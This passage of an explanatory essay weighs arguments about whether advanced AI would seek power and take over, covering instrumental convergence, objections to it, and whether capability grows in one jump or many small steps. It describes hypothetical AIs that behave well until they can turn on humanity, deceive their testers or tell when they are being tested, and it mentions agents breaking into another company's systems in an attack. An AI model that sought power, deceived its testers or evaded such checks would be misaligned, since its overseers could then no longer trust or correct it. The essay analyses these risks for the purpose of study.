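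Convergence can also make other evidence, such as past behaviour, less reliable. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with people because that is currently the best way to do it. If it ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would immediately turn against them, and years of good behaviour would have given no warning.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks this may not help much with prediction, because people can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. It is hard to say, for example, whether a mayor or a newspaper owner is more powerful, because each can do things that the other cannot. Tarsney finds the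 claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could do whatever the mayor or the newspaper owner could.

Another objection concerns what to expect from an agent whose desires are unknown and treated as random. Suppose the agent must choose between a corridor that leads to five rooms and one that leads to a single room. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the six rooms, it will take the first corridor five times out of six, because that corridor leaves more options open. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a similar mathematical result, that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to involve seeking power.

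Critics of convergence object that in other simple models of choice, an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of promoting its own survival or acquiring resources. Defenders can reply that nothing in those models works like acquiring resources, which is valuable because of what it makes possible later. Neither kind of model gives the odds for a real AI, because developers do not choose its training at random.

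In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it. Agents usually have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. An ambitious employee might get promoted faster by ruining a colleague's reputation, but she may choose not to because she likes the colleague. Thorstad concludes that people who predict an AI takeover must also show that AIs would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to completely disempower humanity to gain power.

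Thorstad's objection is stronger if taking over would be difficult and require many actions that the AI dislikes, because a moderate concern for people could then be enough to stop it. An AI that could take over easily and in many different ways might find one that its other motives didn't rule out. The objection is therefore weakest for the most powerful systems, which are also the ones where Tarsney finds convergence most predictive.

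There is little direct evidence. *Institutional AI* reports a review that found no clear examples of AIs seeking power fully and intentionally, and suggests that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough to do so. This may be true, but anyone who says so should also say how sophisticated a system would have to be before a lack of power-seeking counted against the theory.

### One jump or many small steps

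The usefulness of these grounds depends partly on how much a new system differs from those people have already studied. Carlsmith concedes that tests are a weaker guide when an AI becomes more capable just as it gets its first real opportunity to seize power. Greater intelligence might lead it to reinterpret its values or notice options it had never considered, or it might start to deceive its testers. He recommends increasing an AI's capabilities only while it has no such opportunity, and then studying the new version thoroughly before trusting it with anything dangerous.

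Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp difference between the AIs that people can safely test and the first one that could kill everyone. According to Kraus, they compare the situation to that of engineers who have tested a spacecraft only on Earth and expect it to survive near Mars. They also argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would have more options.

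Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period instead. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not easily take over the world. AIs with that much power could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people would see problems and have time to correct them. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break. He suggests they may be assuming AI will leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew several times larger than those of chimpanzees, though nobody knows whether it will.

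After a sudden jump in capability, people would have to rely on a theory of how an AI's motives develop and whether they persist through a large increase in intelligence. No one has a detailed, well-tested theory of this kind. Instrumental convergence would still apply, but would give only a rough idea of what the AI might want.

If AI systems improve in many small steps, each prediction has to cover only a small increase in capability. Small steps are not automatically safe, because the chance of at least one wrong prediction grows with each step. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of going as predicted, the chance that all of them do is about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. The main advantage of small steps is that people can discover a wrong prediction and fix the problem before continuing. This requires that they have enough time between steps, that the AI isn't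 deceiving them on tests, and that they can survive the mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that going slowly would help. They compare AIs to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown to roast their owners, no matter how slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that, unlike dragons, language models exist, and that they became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and fixing problems.

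That record comes from models that could do little to stop people from correcting them. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that AIs may be entering the middle period that Barnett and colleagues describe, since the agents could break into another company's systems but could not prevent an investigation. The attack gave developers the kind of warning that gradual progress is supposed to provide. But gradual progress could eventually produce an AI whose mistakes people couldn't undo, and people might not know in advance which step would produce it.

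Carlsmith suggests a way to make that step smaller. Developers could check a random sample of an AI's work and keep training it on the results. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, the tasks where it could do serious harm would look the same to it as those it had been trained on. This works only if the AI can't tell them apart, and S.K. thinks the most advanced models can probably already tell when people are testing them.
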